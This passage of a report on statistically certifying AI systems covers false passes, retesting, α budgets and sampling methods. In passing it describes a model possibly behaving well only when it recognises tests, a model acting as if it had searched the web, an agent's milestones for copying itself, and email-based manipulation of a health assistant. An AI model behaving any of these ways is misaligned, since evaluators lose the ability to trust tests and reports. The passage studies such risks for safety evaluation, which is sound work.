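If the true correlation is 0.4, the strictest rule releases about 4.3 unacceptable checkpoints on average instead of 0.4. Precision falls by 32 percentage points as a result, about twice the drop from allowing one missed test when the correlation is 0.2.

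All these figures are model calculations, not measurements of real tests. Pollanen chose the error rates and correlations as illustrations, and assumed that every test has the same error rates and that every pair of tests is equally correlated. Real test sets may contain groups of tests that share a data source or a grader.

Measuring the correlation requires a set of models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable, and public benchmark scores don't include that information. A developer could instead measure directly how often a release rule makes mistakes. But suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that at least 99% of the models a rule approves are acceptable, is choosing among 20 rules, and faces 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. Even for a rule that approves at least 30% of acceptable models, Pollanen calculates that the developer would need to test about 221,000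 unacceptable models, and the rule would have to reject all of them.

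## What happens when a system is repaired and retested, or the best of several is chosen?

The 5% limit on false passes applies to one frozen system that an evaluator tests once on fresh data. If the developer can try again after a fail, or submit many versions and release any that passes, an unsafe system has more than one chance to pass.

The proof for the pass-all rule holds only if nobody used the certification data to choose the system. A developer who picks the version with the best certification results is selecting partly for luck.

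### Repeated attempts

Suppose a developer submits T versions, all of them unsafe, and the evaluator tests each on a new sample. Each version passes with probability at most α, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as

1 − (1 − α)^T.

With α at 5%, this probability is 23% after five attempts, 40% after ten and 64% after 20. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the same formula for AI systems that keep changing, and note that the probability approaches 100% as updates continue. The formula holds even if the versions are nearly identical, because testing each one on fresh samples makes the errors independent.

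These figures apply to versions that barely exceed one threshold and do very well on the other criteria. In the running example, a system with twice the permitted violation rate on one criterion has at most a 0.25% chance of passing a single test and at most a 2.5% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Retesting is more common when there are many criteria, because more systems fail by mistake. The system that is ten times safer than every threshold fails 399 times out of 400, so its developer can reasonably blame bad luck and ask for another test. Ten attempts raise its chance of a certificate from 0.25% to 2.5%. But ten attempts raise the chance from 5% to 40% for a system that barely exceeds one threshold and never violates the other 19 criteria. Under the larger plan, with 9,154 uses per criterion, the safe system's developer would rarely need a second attempt.

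### Choosing among many candidates

A single training run can produce dozens of saved versions, each giving the developer another chance to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search among up to 100 candidates, testing each on 2,048 examples. Every candidate was slightly harmful, with a true average loss of 0.0205, just over the tolerance of 0.02.

With 100 candidates, releasing any that passed an uncorrected test at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. That rate implies that each candidate passed about 3.6% of the time, so each individual test stayed within its 5% error limit. Dividing the 5% level by 100 reduced the rate of harmful releases to 3.0%.

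The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent. Versions from one training run tend to give similar answers to the same prompts, which would lower the uncorrected rule's risk below the simulated 97.5%. The corrected rule keeps the risk at or below 5% whether or not the results are related.

### Separating development data from certification data

The simplest remedy is to keep the search away from the certification data:

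1. Before the search begins, the evaluator sets aside a certification sample that the developer never sees.
2. The developer compares, tunes and repairs candidates on other data, as often as necessary.
3. The developer freezes one candidate.
4. The evaluator tests it once at the full α. If it fails, the current system stays in use.

If the developer chooses a candidate using development data and certifies it on a second dataset, the result needs no correction, however many candidates the developer tried. The developer has to obtain that second dataset and also choose more cautiously, because a candidate that only just meets the limits on development data will probably fail certification.

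In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues searched 441 mixtures of an old and a new model, kept a safety margin during the search and certified one mixture. None of the 4,000 trials at each sample size released a harmful mixture. With 128 examples per criterion in each dataset, however, the average gain from the released models was only about 15% of the best safe mixture's gain. With 2,048 examples, it was 72%.

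According to Zhang and colleagues, repairing a system after it fails certification starts a new attempt. The new attempt needs either new data or a plan for repeated testing that the evaluator set in advance.

### Dividing α among candidates

If the developer wants several candidates certified, the evaluator can divide α among them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a general framework for this:

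1. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the limit.
2. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each candidate. If there are several criteria, this is the largest p-value across them, as in the intersection-union test.
3. The evaluator applies a rule that keeps the chance of passing any unsafe candidate at or below α. The Bonferroni rule passes a candidate if its p-value is at most α divided by the number of candidates.
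4. The developer may release any candidate that passes.

In the last step, the developer can choose the candidate that performed best on the certification data, because the guarantee covers all passing candidates together. The evaluator divides α by the number of candidates but not by the number of criteria.

In the running example, certifying a single candidate takes 2,995 clean uses per criterion. Certifying ten takes 5,296 per criterion for each candidate, and certifying 100 takes 7,598. The same prompts can be used for all the candidates, but the evaluator has to grade each candidate's outputs. With 20 criteria, that means grading about 15 million outputs for 100 candidates, compared with 59,900 for one.

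Keeping false fails rare takes even more testing. With ten candidates, the evaluator would need about 14,150 uses per criterion and an acceptance number of five for a system ten times safer than required to have a 93% chance of passing.

### Testing in a fixed order

The evaluator can test each candidate at the full α, instead of dividing α among them, by using a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. The developer may then release any candidate that passed.

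This works because a false pass can occur only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes. If that candidate fails, testing stops before reaching any other unsafe candidate. The first unsafe candidate passes with probability at most α, so the probability of any false pass is also at most α, however many unsafe candidates come later.

The developer must choose the order without looking at the certification data. Sometimes the candidates have a natural order. If they differ only in how strict a safety filter is, the developer can start with the strictest and work towards more permissive settings, which are probably more useful but less safe.

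However, one unlucky failure blocks every later candidate. Even if every candidate is safe and has a 95% chance of passing its own test, the evaluator reaches the tenth only 63% of the time when the results are independent. If the first candidate fails, the developer has nothing to release. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, dividing α by their number, so that one failure does not end the whole search.

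This method suits a developer who already has several candidates. It does not let a developer repair a failed system and test it again, because the failure ends the sequence.

### A budget of α across releases

A developer who updates a system for years does not know how many tests it will need, so the evaluator can't divide α equally. Instead, the evaluator can give each attempt a smaller share than the last, with shares that add up to no more than α. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a series in which attempt t gets

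α / (t × (t + 1)).

The shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which add up to one. The chance of ever passing an unsafe version is then at most α, even if the attempts never end. The table applies this series to the running example, with a total α of 5%.

| Attempt | α for this attempt | Clean uses needed per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 4,786 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,693 |
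| 100 | 0.0005% | 12,210 |

The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the attempt number, so the hundredth test needs only about three times as many uses as the first. But each attempt needs a fresh sample of the size required for that attempt.

Sun and colleagues combined such a budget with a pass-all test for each update. They studied two AI data analysts, one judging whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a new app feature. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed one change per round for ten rounds. Each analyst's rate of false claims of equivalence or improvement was supposed to stay at or below 5%. Without the procedure, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With it, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power they could have gained from the best valid updates.

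Evaluators with limited data do much worse. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated a deployment that applied for certification 24 times, with 400 trials per application and a failure limit of 5%. In each application, the system had a 70% chance of having a 2% failure rate, which counted as acceptable, and a 30% chance of having a failure rate of exactly 5%, which counted as unacceptable.

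| How the evaluator sets α | Sequences with at least one false certificate | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 23% | 94% |
| Halved at each application | 1% | 21% |
| α-investing | 34% | 92% |

Under *α-investing*, each certificate adds to the α available for later tests, and each refusal reduces it. This roughly limits the share of certificates that are false, which was 2.7% in the simulation, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. That may be acceptable for mistakes a developer can quickly reverse, but it is a poor fit for hazards where a single false certificate could lead to a catastrophe.

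The halving rule did badly partly because α shrank quickly while the sample stayed at 400. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem because they could simulate as much new data as they needed. A safety evaluator who needs new expert-written attacks for every attempt is closer to the situation deVadoss simulated.

A budget also requires someone to count the attempts. If a developer can take a failed system to another laboratory, or register it as a new product, the count starts again. deVadoss suggests that a regulator set one budget for the whole company and let the company divide it among its systems.

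### The price of choice for an auditor

A vendor may claim that at least one setting of a classifier meets a standard. An auditor who wants to refute that claim does not need to correct α, but does need more data when the vendor has more settings to choose from. Cieślak and Czyżewski calculated how much more data is needed.

In their main case, a setting consists of up to K ranges of confidence scores within which the classifier answers. It must answer at least a share κ of all inputs, and every setting misses the error target by at least γ. For large K and small γ, the number of labelled examples the auditor needs is roughly proportional to

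K × (1 − κ) / (κ × γ²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Allowing twice as many ranges about doubles the sample, and halving γ quadruples it. Choice is cheaper to audit when the classifier must answer most inputs, because the vendor can then leave out fewer of the difficult ones. In a simulation with four ranges, the extra cost was 4.4 times smaller when the classifier had to answer 90% of inputs than when it had to answer 50%.

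The audit needs more data because luck can make a setting look good, just as it can help a developer with 100 candidates. With many settings, one will probably avoid most of the errors in a small sample, and the auditor cannot refute the claim while that setting looks good. Cieślak and Czyżewski also proved that, in the worst case, no valid audit needs much less data. Failing to refute the claim does not certify any setting.

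### Repairing only the observed violations

Suppose a system violates one criterion in 0.5% of uses, five times the threshold, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A test on 2,995 prompts will find about 15 violations. If the developer blocks those 15 prompts and changes nothing else, the same test will find no violations every time it is repeated, although the violation rate is still almost 0.5%. The chance of finding no violations in a fresh sample of the same size would be about one in three million.

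Sun and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, in which an update would pass the old benchmark by answering every stored test case correctly but would be wrong on all other data. Software repair provides a less artificial example. In *P2Patch* (2026), 41% of runs produced a patch that stopped the original attack but left the same flaw open to another one.

Repairs can also work on cases the developer did not use to make them. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested repairs to the instructions of an AI health assistant that attackers tried to manipulate by email. On 13 attacks that the repair procedure had not used, violations fell from 29 of 39 runs to 5 of 39. However, the researchers had already seen these attacks while building and exploring the benchmark, so the attacks were not fresh data.

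With another model, a repair reduced violations from 9 of 84 runs to none. The 84 runs consisted of three runs of each of 28 known attacks. Even if they had been independent draws from real use, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3.5%. *Safe Personal RSI* states that its approval rule gives no statistical safety guarantee.

An evaluator can safely reuse a test set under strict conditions. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) considers an evaluator who tells the developer only whether each version passed. Over ten rounds, the possible sequences of passes and fails can lead to at most 1,023 different versions, so the evaluator can divide α by 1,023. In the running example, this takes 9,922 clean uses per criterion, and the same prompts serve all ten rounds. Ten fresh samples, with α divided by ten, would take 52,960 prompts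 per criterion in total. However, the developer does not learn which criterion or prompt failed, and so has little idea what to repair.

Prompts that produced violations before a repair are still useful as a check that can block a release. If the repaired system repeats a violation, the repair did not work, but a clean result on those prompts is only weak evidence about how the system handles others. The evaluator also has to retest all 20 criteria after a repair, because a change that fixes one may worsen another.

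### Small permitted declines add up

A system can also get worse over many updates without a single false pass if the evaluator compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a small decline. If each update is allowed to raise a violation rate by 0.02 percentage points, ten updates can raise it by 0.2 points, twice the threshold in the running example.

Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and tolerated a loss of up to five percentage points on either. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated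 from version to version.

When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last approved one, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. When it required each new version to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, both ended at about 78%.

Comparing new versions only with the original prevents this decline but can allow later improvements to disappear. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Both measures ended at 74.9% when the regulator compared new versions only with the original, and at 79.9% when it compared them with all earlier approved versions.

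In the running example, every version must meet the same threshold of one violation in 1,000 uses, so permitted declines cannot raise a system's violation rate above it. They can still use up the safety margin of a system that started well below the threshold. Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions protects that margin, but this is another pass-all rule, and every approval adds a comparison that a good update can fail by chance.

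## What do many separate passes say about the system as a whole?

Each of the 20 passes puts an upper limit on the violation rate for one criterion, but a violation of any criterion can harm someone. The *total violation rate* is the probability that one use violates at least one criterion. If all 20 rates were at the 0.1% threshold and no output violated more than one criterion, the total would be 2%. Finding no violations of any criterion in the running example supports a much lower limit on the total, about 0.1%.

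### Bounding the total violation rate

The calculation is simplest when the evaluator grades every output on all the criteria. Each output then either violates at least one criterion or violates none, so if n outputs are all clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the total violation rate, regardless of the number of criteria.

In the running example, each criterion has its own sample. Suppose for now that all the samples come from the same distribution of uses. Adding the 20 upper bounds of 0.1% gives a total of at most 2%, which is 20 times higher than necessary. If all 20 rates were as high as their separate bounds, it would be practically impossible for all 20 samples to be clean. In general, for K criteria with n clean uses each, adding the bounds gives 3K/n, which is K times higher than necessary.

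A better bound comes from the probability of the whole clean record:

1. Let p₁ to p_K be the violation rates. The sample for criterion i is clean with probability (1 − p_i)^n, which is at most e^(−n × p_i).
2. The samples are independent, so the probability that all of them are clean is at most e^(−n × (p₁ + … + p_K)).
3. Setting this to 5% gives n × (p₁ + … + p_K) = 2.996, so the sum of the rates is at most about 3/n.
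4. The total violation rate cannot exceed the sum of the rates, so it is also at most 3/n.

Reliability engineers use the same result for products that break if any part breaks. Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov, in *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, credit it to a 1964 paper by Mirnyi and Solovyev and concede that it seems paradoxical at first. They explain it by imagining that the tested parts had been assembled into complete products. An evaluator could similarly put the first output from each of the 20 samples into one bundle, the second outputs into another, and so on. That makes 2,995 clean bundles, each of which could have contained a violation of any criterion.

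Calculating one confidence limit for a whole system can give a much higher limit than combining separate limits for its parts, even with few tests. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, considers a product with two essential parts, one that passed all six of its tests and one that passed all eight. Combining separate limits for the parts, with a Bonferroni correction, gives 90% confidence that the product works at least 42% of the time. The joint calculation raises this to 68%.

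*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) derives such bounds for software in nuclear protection systems, where engineers often cannot test the complete system. The method does not assume that components fail independently in use. The worst case is the same as Berger's, with all the remaining risk in a single component.

### What happens when a fixed budget is split?

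The joint bound stays at 3/n only if every criterion keeps its n tests. If the evaluator divides a fixed budget of N tests equally among K criteria, each criterion gets N/K tests and the joint bound becomes 3K/N. The table shows four ways to test 20 criteria, all with no failures. A check means grading one output on one criterion.

| Test plan | Outputs | Checks | Checks per criterion | Bound on the total violation rate |
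|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 outputs divided among the criteria | 2,995 | 2,995 | about 150 | 2% |
| 2,995 outputs, each graded on all 20 | 2,995 | 59,900 | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| A separate sample of 2,995 for each criterion | 59,900 | 59,900 | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 59,900 outputs, each graded on all 20 | 59,900 | 1,198,000 | 59,900 | 0.005% |

In every row, the bound depends on how many times the evaluator checked each criterion. It therefore makes sense to grade each output on every criterion when outputs cost more to generate than to grade.

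However, a sample of ordinary use may barely test the rarer hazards. If one request in 100,000 asks for weapon instructions, 59,900 ordinary requests have a 55% chance of including none. A system that answers every such request could therefore show no failures. The bound of 0.005% on all uses would still be correct, because the true failure rate is 0.001%, but nobody would have tested how the system handles weapon requests. For this reason, the running example draws each sample from a distribution suited to its criterion.

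Results from such samples must be weighted before they can bound the violation rate across all uses. Suppose requests fall into 20 equally common classes, and a request in each class can violate only that class's criterion. Each violation rate then applies to a twentieth of all uses, so the bound of 0.1% on the sum of the rates becomes 0.005% of all uses. This equals 3/N for the full 59,900 tests, so splitting the tests among the classes does not loosen the bound here. If the classes are not equally common, the number of tests in each should be proportional to its frequency in real use, as Bishop and Povyakalo recommend in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. If one class turns out to be twice as common in use as it was in the tests, the bound doubles, because all the remaining risk could be in that class.

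### Unequal samples and observed violations

When sample sizes differ, the least-tested criterion determines the bound on the sum of the failure rates. Suppose 19 criteria each have 30,000 tests with no failures, and the last has only 300. The bound is about 1%, and more tests of the other 19 would not lower it. Spreading the same 570,300 tests evenly across all 20 would have given a bound of about 0.01%.

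Backups change this calculation. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a protection system that has three differently built units and fails only if at least two fail. With 1,000 clean tests of each unit, the bound on system failure is 0.15%, compared with 0.3% if any single failure were enough. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) shows that the best test plan for a system with backups can leave one component untested. A list of safety criteria has no such backups, so if one criterion is untested, the total has no useful bound.

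If the evaluator observes violations and the samples are equal in size, the bound on the sum of the violation rates depends on the total number of violations. Six violations across the 20 samples of 2,995 give a bound of 11.84/2,995, or about 0.4%. If the six violations were on six different criteria, adding the separate bounds would give about 2.35%.

The system that is ten times safer than every threshold averages six violations. If no violations overlap, its true total violation rate is 0.2%, well within the 2% that the thresholds allow together. The zero-violation rule fails it almost every time because a clean record on all 20 criteria is evidence for a total rate of at most 0.1%, a much stricter standard than the thresholds. The larger plan, with 9,154 uses and up to four violations per criterion, can pass a system with as many as 80 violations. The bound on that system's total rate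 would be just over 1%. Two certificates with the same thresholds and the same α can therefore support very different claims about the whole system.

No such simple formula exists when sample sizes differ and some tests find violations. One violation in 300 uses suggests a less safe system than one in 30,000, so the evaluator has to decide before testing how to rank all possible results from best to worst. A computer then searches for the least safe system that could plausibly have done as well as the one tested. Li warns that stopping this search too early makes the system look safer than the data justify. In the example with six and eight clean tests, an incomplete search could give a reliability of 72% instead of 68%, and the actual confidence would be at most 88.7%, not the stated 90%.

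### From a rate to a number of violations

A total violation rate of one in 1,000 means 100,000 expected violations in 100 million uses. If the system were exactly at each of the 20 thresholds and the violations never overlapped, the expected number would be two million.

To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of violations in 100 million uses is at most one, an evaluator would need about 300 million clean uses, meaning uses without a violation. A system exactly at that limit would still have a 63% chance of at least one violation. For a 95% chance of no violations, the rate must be below about one in two billion uses. Showing this with the same confidence takes about 5.8 billion clean uses, 58 times the planned deployment.

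In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had a newer model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. This error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

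Rare failures are a separate problem. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The simulation has about a 10% chance of including it, but 100 million real conversations would include about ten cases.

Users can also retry a request until they get the answer they want. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, and with 10,000 answers per request, 74% produced at least one. An evaluator who multiplies a violation rate by the expected number of uses therefore has to count retries, which a sample of first requests would leave out.

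### How likely is it that a certified system is safe?

The probability that a certified system meets every threshold depends on how likely it was to do so before the tests. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of meeting a given criterion, and the test wrongly fails 5% of systems that meet it and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 such systems, 900 meet the criterion and 855 of them pass, while 100 don't meet it and 5 of them pass. A system that passes therefore has a 99.4% chance (855/860) of meeting the criterion.

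If there are 100 criteria and everything about them is independent, the probability that a system that passes all 100 tests meets every criterion is 0.994^100, or about 56%.

| Criteria | Systems that are safe before testing | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Certified systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 0.6% | 1 in 8 million | 56% |

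The chance that an unsafe system passes never exceeds the α of 5% and falls steeply as criteria are added. But the last column also depends on how many systems are safe and how often those pass, and both fall too. With 100 criteria, nearly every system exceeds at least one threshold, so unsafe systems receive almost as many certificates as the few safe ones, even though only a tiny fraction of unsafe systems pass. The tests are still very informative, because passing them all raises the probability that a system is safe from one in 38,000 to 56%.

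For a 95% probability that all 100 criteria are truly met, each would need a probability of about 99.95%. With the same prior and power, this requires an α of about 0.44% for each test. A regulator who only wants to limit the false-pass rate can leave α at 5%, but one who wants most certificates to be correct may need to lower it as the list of criteria grows.

The same arithmetic affects *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI model would not make cyberattacks unacceptably more dangerous. All seven parts of the argument had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence in judgements about the future.

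Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each criterion assumes that the criteria are independent. Adding up the chances of failing each one gives a lower limit on the probability of meeting them all without that assumption, as in the Bonferroni correction. If each of 100 criteria has a 0.58% chance of not being met, these chances add up to 58%, so the probability that all are met is at least 42%. It can be as high as 99.4% if any system that fails one criterion fails them all.

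### How shared causes change the answer

Whether a system meets different criteria often depends on a shared cause, such as the quality of the developer's safety training. Suppose half of all developers are careful and their systems meet each criterion 99% of the time, while other developers' systems do so 81% of the time. The average is still 90%. But a system that passes all 100 tests almost certainly comes from a careful developer, so the probability that it meets every criterion is 95% instead of 56%.

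Shared causes of test error have the opposite effect. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the tests are broken in a way that lets any system pass, perhaps because the system recognises tests and behaves well only during them. The probability that a system with 100 passes meets every criterion then drops from 95% to about 26%. Even a safe system would pass all 100 working tests only 0.6% of the time, so a perfect record is more likely to come from broken tests. If working tests rarely failed a safe system, a perfect record would be weaker evidence that the tests are broken.

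Software engineers have found a similar effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs of an assessor who slightly doubts that the tests are independent. As the software passes more tests without a failure, this confidence rises more slowly than the usual formula predicts, peaks and then falls towards zero.

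Some evidence suggests that an AI system could recognise its tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional evaluation and 5.4% of those from real conversations. Before treating 100 passes as independent evidence, an evaluator has to rule out the possibility that the model behaves better when tested, though these results do not show that it does.

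### When harm requires several steps

Some harms happen only if an AI agent succeeds at several steps. To copy itself to another computer, for example, an agent might have to gain access, transfer its files and start the copy. An agent that cannot complete every step cannot cause this kind of harm, even if it has a violation that breaks a pass-all standard.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalysed a published test of two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a task with four milestones. In the original test, researchers started each model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and each model failed all 40 of its runs. The reanalysis calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

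The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record certifies the 1% limit for 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record certifies the limit for only 10 attempts.

Both results start from the joint probability of the 40 failures. If the agent had an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, it would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time. Its chance of passing four milestones in a row would be 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. Multiplying four separate upper bounds of 31% gives a much looser limit of about one in 110.

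An agent that loses all its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row. In 169 attempts, such a run could begin in 166 places, so the chance of getting one is at most 166 × 0.088^4, or just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. Its chance of getting them is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

An evaluator needs more tests if an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tests in total if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none. The evaluator therefore has to find out whether an agent can keep stolen passwords, saved files or working accounts after a failed attempt.

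These figures also assume that the agent's chance of success at each milestone in real use is never higher than in the tests, whatever happened earlier. An agent could break this assumption by learning from its failures or by finding a route around a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites earlier research in which milestone tests sometimes understated how often agents completed a whole task.

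A shared cause can break the assumption too. Suppose 1% of targets are so poorly defended that every attempt on them succeeds, and all attempts on other targets fail. Tests of two milestones, each on newly chosen targets, would show a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of passing both milestones in two attempts on the same target, but the real chance is 1%. If successes at different milestones can coincide like this, Bishop and Povyakalo's method still gives a valid but much weaker bound. The 40 failed runs then show only that the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most about 9%, instead of one in 16,600.

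## Can better test methods cut the number of samples?

Better test methods can cut the number of samples, in some cases by a factor of a thousand. The large savings all require some knowledge of where violations occur, and an evaluator with many criteria needs that knowledge for each one.

| Method | Saving | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential testing | Up to about half | A verdict with a valid α | A stopping rule fixed in advance |
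| Importance sampling | From none to 156 times | An estimate, or a valid bound with a suitable formula | Sampling every region where violations occur |
| Extrapolation | 100 times or more | An estimate | Rare prompts continuing the trend of common ones |
| Stronger red-teaming | One campaign for thousands of prompts | Evidence for or against safety | Known success rates on safe and unsafe systems |
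| Partial proof | 1/w, if a fraction w remains unproved | A valid bound | A correct proof and a known w |

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An evaluator who plans a fixed number of uses cannot extend the test after seeing the results without raising the chance of a false pass. A sequential test avoids this with a rule, set in advance, that allows for checking after every use. The best-known version, the *sequential probability ratio test*, compares two possible violation rates. In the running example these could be the threshold of one in 1,000 and a safer rate of one in 10,000:

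1. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1.
2. Each clean use multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, because a clean use is slightly more likely at the safer rate.
3. Each violation divides the ratio by ten, because a violation is ten times more likely at the threshold.
4. The criterion passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

If the system is exactly at the threshold, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs. A positive quantity with an average of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so α is at most 5%.

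In the sequential test, a system with no violations passes after 3,327 uses, and each violation adds about 2,560 uses to that number. A system fails if it has two violations in about the first 1,780 uses. A system with a true violation rate of one in 10,000 passes 98% of the time, after an average of about 4,250 uses. A fixed plan with similar power takes about 6,300 uses, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when a dangerous capability is truly absent.

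The saving is larger with 20 criteria. To give the safe system a 95% chance of passing them all, the evaluator can lower the failing ratio from 1/20 to about 1/180. The test then takes about 4,400 uses per criterion on average, compared with 9,154 for the fixed plan. The evaluator can also stop the whole test as soon as any criterion fails. Whether the criteria have similar triggers makes no difference, because each has its own ratio.

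If a system's violation rate lies between the two rates, at about 0.04%, the ratio can take a long time to reach either stopping limit. The evaluator can cap the number of uses and count an undecided result as a fail, which keeps α at or below 5%. But under any stopping rule of this kind, ruling out rare violations still takes many uses. For a threshold of one in 100,000, even a perfect system would need more than 300,000 uses to pass.

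### Sampling risky cases more often

Importance sampling tests risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this by giving them less weight. Each case's weight is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of requests are in code, and the system violates a criterion on 5% of those and never on other requests. The true violation rate is 0.05%. A plain sample of 10,000 requests would contain about five violations, with a typical error of 45% in the estimated rate. If the evaluator instead drew half the sample from requests in code, the sample would contain about 250 violations. Each would have a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so together they would count as five, and the estimate would still be 0.05%. The typical error would fall to 6%. Plain sampling would need about 50 times as many requests to match that.

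Suppose the evaluator doesn't know about another kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of use and always produces a violation. The true rate is then 0.15%, which is over the threshold. An evaluator who tested only requests in code would still estimate 0.05%, and a larger sample would make that wrong estimate look more precise. In the half-and-half sample, about five of the unknown requests would turn up among the other 5,000. Each has a weight of almost 2, which brings the estimate to about 0.15%.

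For this reason, evaluators often use a *defensive mixture*, in which part of the sample always comes from the ordinary distribution. This also limits the weights, which cannot exceed 2 if half the draws are ordinary.

### From an estimate to a valid bound

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for weighted results, to which the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply. The new bound adds two margins to the weighted estimate, one based on how much the weighted results vary and one based on the largest possible weight.

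The second margin makes the bound a poor choice for clean results. With a maximum weight of 2 and 95% confidence, n clean draws give a bound of about 17/n, compared with 3/n for plain sampling. Even in the example with requests in code, where importance sampling greatly improves the estimate, this bound is tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound only above roughly 300,000 draws.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on simulated machines. DNV, the risk-assurance company that co-wrote the paper, describes three stages in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*: find the dangerous region, target it and certify the result. In the first stage, a statistical model estimates the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions and selects new tests near it.

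In one simulation, a car had to brake behind another. Some combinations of speed and distance counted as safe on the assumption that the car would brake hard, but the simulated car braked more gently, so 0.845% of these combinations led to a collision. Nearly all the collisions were close to the edge of the supposedly safe region. The gap between the bound on the collision rate and the true rate shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, whereas with plain sampling it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

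In the second simulation, a drone had to stay within a range of heights. The learned region missed some of the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues took only 15% of the sample from it. After a million flights, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. The defensive mixture kept the bound valid despite the missed failures, but the improvement was small because plain sampling's bound was already close to the true rate. DNV adds that such a bound depends on the simulator being realistic and the evaluator having the right distribution of operating conditions.

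### The five-nines study

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one error in 100,000. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure rare errors in school mathematics. They turned nine problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers, and tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

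The errors clustered around particular values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a fraction was 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini's occurred when an area was 35. Kim and colleagues found such values with the *cross-entropy method*. They started with a uniform sample, made the values that appeared in the errors more likely in the next sample, and repeated this for ten rounds. They then mixed the result with the original distribution and reweighted.

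The reduction in the number of problems needed depended heavily on the template and on how many answers the model gave to each problem. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote among several answers and counted an error only if the vote was wrong. The table shows how many times more problems plain sampling needed to get an equally narrow confidence interval.

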